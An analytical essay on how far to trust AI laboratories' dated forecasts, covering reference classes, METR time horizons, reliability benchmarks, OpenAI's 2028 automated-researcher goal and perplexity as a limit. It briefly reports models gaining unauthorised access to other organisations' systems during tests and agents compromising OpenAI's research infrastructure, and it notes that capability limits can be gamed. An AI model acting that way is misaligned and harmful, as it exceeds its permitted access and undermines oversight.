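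No round in the third quarter was that large, yet AI still took almost two thirds of global venture funding (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). In the United States, AI's share of deal value over the first nine months was a record 82.7% (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November.

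Mills reports that Anthropic has also made $750 billion of computing commitments, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company in that position needs investors to expect fast progress, so its motive to exaggerate is at least as strong as that of the self-driving car companies.

A motive does not show that a particular statement is wrong, though, and it doesn't always lead a company to promise more. Altman and Amodei softened their forecasts about office jobs as their share sales approached, so a company may promise less when its audience prefers that. The investors also differ from those in Brown and Michael's account. Huxiu reports that corporate investors took part in deals worth 87.9% of American AI venture funding, and that cloud companies use their investments to secure long contracts for computing. These companies know the technology well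 and may profit from the contracts even if the forecasts are wrong.

### Warnings of danger

Companies do not usually tell people that their products might kill them, so warnings of this kind seem more trustworthy than promises. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, since people may assume that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also do ordinary office work.

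Some investors share this view. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that a severe threat would make spending on AI compulsory, because companies and governments would need it to defend themselves. But other investors feared that such talk might lead the White House to take part of the company and dilute their shares. Both views appear in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit, and this could cause some investors to discount the stock (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

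Anthropic gives a more formal warning in its prospectus. More than 90 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The website The State of AI argues that such warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas managers are legally liable for what they write in a prospectus.

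That makes the warning more credible, but only a little. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Lawyers therefore have more reason to include a remote risk than to leave it out. The passages Mills quotes also contain no dates or probabilities to score. The warnings did not visibly hurt the sale, as the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

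A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. In a TechCrunch discussion summarised in iFeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), the editor Anthony Ha distinguished Coxon, who gave up his job, from executives who often talk about the risk. A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until its rivals agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares.

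A laboratory takes a greater risk when it admits a specific failure. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Such an admission also signals to investors that the models are powerful, but it can lead to lawsuits and regulation, and the affected organisations can check whether it is true.

### Are AI laboratories like carmakers and telecom firms?

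Like the older industries, AI laboratories need investment and have a gap between a good demonstration and a dependable service. OpenAI's agents finish just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which is enough to produce many impressive demonstrations but not a dependable service. Bajarin's surveys suggest that adoption is slow as well.

Brown and Michael heard a similar argument about whether disappointment in one field is a reason to expect it in the next. A kidney surgeon who admitted having underestimated the obstacles to xenotransplantation expected stem cells to do better, because putting a pig's kidney into a person went "against basic biology". A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls", because scientists in both fields were under pressure to hype their work for money. The surgeon was comparing technologies and the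 researcher incentives. The incentives in AI look much the same as in the earlier fields. AI differs in its technology and in how it reaches people, and either difference could speed up the capability itself or only its use.

AI models can spread faster than self-driving cars because a laboratory can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day, while Waymo needs more cars to carry many more passengers. This shortens the wait between the offered stage and wide use, but it improves the next model only through the revenue it brings in. The gain in use is also limited, because a firm can take years to reorganise its work after buying access.

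AI laboratories also need fewer outsiders to act before people can use their products. Honda could not sell its Level 3 car until Japan changed the law, and remote surgery needs hospitals, insurers and surgeons. A laboratory can usually release a model on its own. Again, this mostly speeds up the use of models. Building a more capable one still depends on suppliers of chips, electricity and buildings. According to Bajarin, TSMC said in July 2026 that its capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was still tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

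The remaining difference is that AI laboratories are their own first users, and this one could speed up capability. Dominguez reports that by August Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour of human work. Hours are a poor measure of progress, but a simple formula gives a sense of the possible effect. Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the research work and does it k times as fast as people would. If people and AI work one after the other, then

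speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its work on developing AI in August. If Claude had done that part instantly and the part people led had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That is less than the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found for Anthropic's benchmark scores, perhaps because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or because benchmark scores overstate progress. The limit rises quickly with AI's share of the work, reaching a fivefold speed-up at 80%.

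The speed-up that AI brings to research is the best reason to expect AI forecasts to be less late than those of other industries. But chip makers have used computers to design new chips for decades, and that did not overcome the heat limit on clock speeds. The laboratories have also probably allowed for the speed-up in their dates, so anyone who moves those dates earlier because of it may be counting the same effect twice.

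### Late is not never

The opposing argument is that a technology can miss its forecast date and still arrive. Xenotransplantation looked like a clear disappointment in 2003. But in 2024 American surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, and clinical trials of such kidneys began in 2025, 29 years after the date the British company had given. Waymo's driverless rides also came years late, and then spread faster. In September 2026 the company opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at once (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

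Whether a capability arrives late or never arrives matters most when it is dangerous. People preparing for it need to know the probability that it will arrive by a given date, and they can't get that from a verdict such as "they always exaggerate."

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory says a dangerous capability will arrive in two years, and a planner believes that similar past claims turned out as follows.

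| Outcome | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| On time, within two years | 20% | 20% |
| Late, but within four years | 40% | 60% |
| Later still | 25% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

The sceptic is right that the claim will probably prove wrong, since the capability has only a 20% chance of arriving within two years, but it has a 60% chance of arriving within four.

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build. If work starts today, the capability has about a 40% chance of arriving first: 20% in the first two years and, if arrivals are spread evenly, another 20% in the third. If the planner waits two years to see whether the claim was hype, the safeguard will be ready in year five, and the chance that the capability arrives first will be at least 60%.

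The missed deadline is not much comfort either. Once two years have passed without an arrival, only the other 80% of cases remain, and in half of them the capability arrives within the next two years:

40% ÷ 80% = 50%

The risk for the following two years has therefore risen from 20% to 50%, just when the failed claim has made people more relaxed.

Whether to prepare also depends on what is at stake. If preparation costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth paying for when

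p × L > C

where p is the chance that the capability arrives in time to cause the loss. If the loss is 20 times the cost, preparing pays whenever p is above 5%. The difference between the laboratory's confidence and the planner's 60% then changes nothing.

A sceptic can object that this rule would let anyone demand action by describing a large enough disaster. The objection is serious, especially if, as Singh expects, frightened governments would buy more AI. The planner can partly answer it by estimating p from past cases or independent tests, never from how alarming or confident the speaker sounds. The planner also has to count the full cost of preparing, including the other risks that the same money could have reduced.

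### Which past cases to use

The 60% depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Real cases yield quite different figures. The share of cases that arrived within twice the forecast time corresponds to the planner's chance of arrival within four years.

| Reference class | Arrived on time | Arrived within twice the time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
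| Illustrative planner | 20% | 60% | Invented |
| Eight self-driving promises | 0% | 38% so far | Famous, and mostly famous for failing |
| Eight AI laboratory statements whose results are known | 50% | 63% so far | Famous, with very short deadlines |
| Mullins's long-range forecasts | 35%, within 30% of the allowed time | Between 35% and 56% | Ten years or more ahead, and many not about technology |
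| Tech.co's "smart" technology sample | 47% | Between 47% and 73% | Built around familiar products |
| Audit of 214 predictions | 13% | No figure | Written to explain failure |

The self-driving figure counts the Google, Foxx and ERTRAC forecasts as having come true within twice the forecast time, although the ERTRAC case was a Level 3 car that worked at less than half the promised speed. The AI figure relies on OpenAI's own assessment of its research intern and includes Altman's forecast about agents, which came true late. Counting Amodei's forecast about code, which he says came true at Anthropic, would raise the AI figure to 75%. For Mullins and Tech.co, the low end of each range is the share of forecasts that came true roughly on time, and the high end is the share that had come true by the time of the check.

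Choosing a reference class by subject is no easier. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that the share of Wise's forecasts that came true ranged, across 18 fields, from 18% in housing to 78% in the best field. Albright's panel found computing forecasts the most accurate, which would favour the laboratories. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. But a claim that AI will replace half of entry-level office workers is partly a forecast about the economy, and Mullins found economic forecasts the least accurate.

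Since no class fits exactly, a planner can combine two of them. Let w be the weight that someone gives to the self-driving cases, with the rest going to the AI statements. Then

chance within twice the time = w × 38% + (1 − w) × 63%

A sceptic who thinks AI is almost exactly like self-driving cars might set w at 0.9 and get about 40%, while an optimist who sets it at 0.2 gets 58%. Their answers differ by only 18 percentage points, even though they disagree sharply about whether the laboratories are like carmakers. The true uncertainty is wider than that because both classes contain very few cases.

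A planner who should act on any chance above 5% would make the same decision with either answer. The discount matters much more for decisions that make sense only if a claim comes true on schedule. A hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have needed to be nearly certain that software would replace them within a few years, and no reference class in the table would have justified that certainty.

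## How to read a current laboratory roadmap

How far to discount a laboratory's claim depends on what exactly the laboratory has claimed. The cases in telecom, cars and AI suggest seven questions to ask about any dated statement:

1. Is it a target, a forecast or a commitment?
2. Which stage of arrival does the speaker mean: specified, demonstrated, offered to customers or widely used?
3. Under what conditions will the system work?
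4. How reliably will it work under those conditions?
5. Who besides the speaker has to act?
6. What test would settle whether the statement came true?
7. What would outsiders see halfway to the date if the work were on course?

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good test case because the company has published figures on its progress.

### What OpenAI has promised for 2028

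OpenAI announced its goal of building an AI researcher by 2028 in October 2025, on the livestream that also introduced its research intern. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, quoting TechCrunch, describes a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI was more cautious still in an outline of its three main goals, which gave its "internal belief" that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own staff.

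| Wording | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | Whole projects, with nobody steering |
| "can work under human supervision" | Whole projects or large parts of them, with a person in charge |
| "a significant fraction of our research" | A share of the work, which could consist of many small tasks |

Anthropic may already meet the loosest wording, since it estimated that Claude led 26% of its work on developing AI in August 2026.

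"We aim" expresses a target, and "internal belief" expresses a forecast, though OpenAI gave no probability. The Information took the livestream dates as a "very specific prediction". None of this wording is a commitment, but in the same September text OpenAI did commit to slowing or stopping development of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Keeping that commitment could cause it to miss the target.

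The roadmap is probably referring to the stage when the system is used inside OpenAI. OpenAI could reach that stage without selling the system, so outsiders will depend on what the company publishes.

OpenAI left most of the conditions unstated. It named deep learning and alignment as the fields but gave no project size or cost. Cost matters because *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users already spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. The kind of work matters more. OpenAI analysed what its agents do using a scheme by Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more work of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to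 pursue. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, the part of the job that agents do least.

OpenAI depends on few outsiders other than its suppliers to meet its 2028 goal, though governments could intervene and its own safety rules could slow it down. In July 2026 it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its strongest models to more secure environments. The computing power used by those models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models. Restricting one model may therefore delay the 2028 goal less than it first appears to.

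### Why reliability needs its own question

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Most benchmarks measure ability, because they count correct answers in a single try or in the best of several.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both the chance that a model is right on one try and the chance that it is right 16 times in a row, with four tries at each of four similar questions. The team, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each a small variation on the same problem. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and the team calculated both chances from those answers.

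The best five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on 16 in a row. If each model's errors were independent, the average for 16 in a row would be only about 52% to 72%.

| Model | One try | 16 in a row, if errors were independent | 16 in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

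Models beat the figure that assumes independent attempts because they tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. A user can learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but erratic performance takes more work to manage because someone has to check every answer.

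Researchers who supervise an AI system also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to guess which answers need checking. Across 19 types of question, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

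These results make models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, a lower score than the best five models got.

For a research project, small error rates matter because there are many steps, as with the rare failures of self-driving cars. Suppose that a project has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time. If nobody corrects the failures, the chance that all 100 work is

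0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If automatic checks catch and fix nine in ten failures, a step that worked 99% of the time works 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing a 100-step task rises from about 37% to about 90%. Software has many such checks because an agent can run the code and fix what breaks, but nobody has a quick test for whether a research question was worth asking.

### METR's task lengths at 50% and 80%

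METR, a nonprofit evaluator, includes reliability in its best-known measure. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, then runs an AI agent six times on each task. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

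The two can be far apart. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. The curve behind such figures has the form

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^k

where p is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures imply a k of about 0.81. Setting p to 99% then gives a task length of about 30 seconds. Nobody should take the 30 seconds literally. METR publishes no 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task length hardly affects difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. But "a two-hour horizon" clearly means little without the success rate attached.

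A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The task times also come from people who were new to the task, so an experienced employee would need less time.

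By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A correction in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

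The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker at those that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

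There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A test for March 2028

OpenAI has not published a resolution criterion for the automated researcher. One that fits the livestream wording could read:

> By 31 March 2028, OpenAI has given an AI system 20 research areas, each with a budget for a project that would take a skilled researcher about three months. In each area the system has chosen the question, run the experiments and written up the result. People have done nothing except approve spending and enforce safety rules. Outside reviewers, who do not know which reports come from people, judge at least 14 of the 20 reports to be as good as a typical project by OpenAI's own researchers.

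The threshold of 14 is a compromise. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would have a 91% chance of passing, while one that succeeds half the time would have a 6% chance. If the threshold were 16, the weaker system would almost never pass, but the stronger one would fail the test more than a third of the time.

Outside reviewers matter because OpenAI evaluated its own AI research intern. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions, even if OpenAI kept the details secret. METR had a weaker version of that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove confidential evidence, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

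If OpenAI stopped the work for safety reasons, the forecast would still have been wrong. But it would be unfair to call that a broken promise, since OpenAI had said in advance that it might stop.

### What to look for halfway

The midpoint between the livestream and the end of March 2028 falls in mid-January 2027, about six weeks from now. METR's horizons give a rough idea of how much progress the goal requires. A three-month project is about 500 working hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February 2026. The time needed is

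months = doubling time × log₂(500 ÷ 12) ≈ doubling time × 5.4

Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. Cotra gives a little less than two doublings a year for 2019 to 2025, or roughly one every seven months. The 80% column below assumes the 50% horizon stays 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

| Doubling time | 500-hour tasks at 50% success | 500-hour tasks at 80% success |
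|---|---|---|
| Four months | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| Seven months | April 2029 | September 2030 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI would reach its target on time only with both the faster pace and the lower reliability. The starting point is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster pace, that would move the dates by about five months. OpenAI's internal models are probably ahead of the public ones that METR tests, which would bring the dates forward. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, but research projects often do not, which would push the dates back.

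Some observers think the target is too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's Anthropic study as evidence that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation. METR's evaluators, however, were uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models available to them, could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). They made that judgement in September, before METR had finished the Anthropic study.

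Four published measures would show whether OpenAI is on course.

| Sign | Published value | On course in mid-January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours | 35% in October 2026 | About half, if the odds of success keep rising as they have since March |
| METR's 50% horizon for the best model | 12 hours in February 2026 | About 80 hours at the faster pace, 35 at the slower |
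| High-level planning as a share of agents' output at OpenAI | "Minimal" in August 2026 | Clearly growing |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff consider useful | None in November 2026 | At least a few |

The last two deserve the most attention. Agents could complete far more software tasks while people still choose every question. OpenAI would then have a much better intern. OpenAI could also report success rates for tasks that take a week or longer, instead of stopping at eight-hour tasks.

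### Perplexity as a yardstick

Laboratories also disagree about which number should measure progress. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested Jakub Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

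Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose that two models read the sentence "Rain fell all night".

| Actual word | Older model's probability | Newer model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| fell | 1/4 | 1/2 |
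| all | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| night | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Product | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| Perplexity | 256^(1/4) = 4 | 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity is exact, takes little compute to measure, and does not require ever harder tasks, which METR has struggled to provide.

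Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The way companies train models supports his view. Training on text lowers perplexity directly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which can make it a far better programmer without making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model's skills after the model's predictions stopped improving.

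Some tricks for changing a perplexity score are easy to prevent. The score depends on how a model divides text into pieces, which may be longer or shorter than a word. If a model gave the whole sentence the same probability of 1/256 but read it as two pieces instead of four, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Laboratories could prevent this by agreeing to count by the character. It would be harder to stop a company from leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data.

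Perplexity, like 5G's peak data rate of 20 gigabits per second, is precise and easy to compare but some distance from what people care about. However, equipment makers wanted the peak rate to look high, while a laboratory near an agreed limit would want its model to look weak. Regulators also had a better measure of 5G, because anyone can test a phone's speed, but there is no such direct measure of AI capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement. METR's time horizons have this problem too, since Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

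A limit based on several measures would be harder to evade, because a company would have to hide its model's ability on all of them. Perplexity alone also could not show whether the laboratory had met its 2028 goal, because a model could predict text better than any before it and still need a person to choose its research questions.
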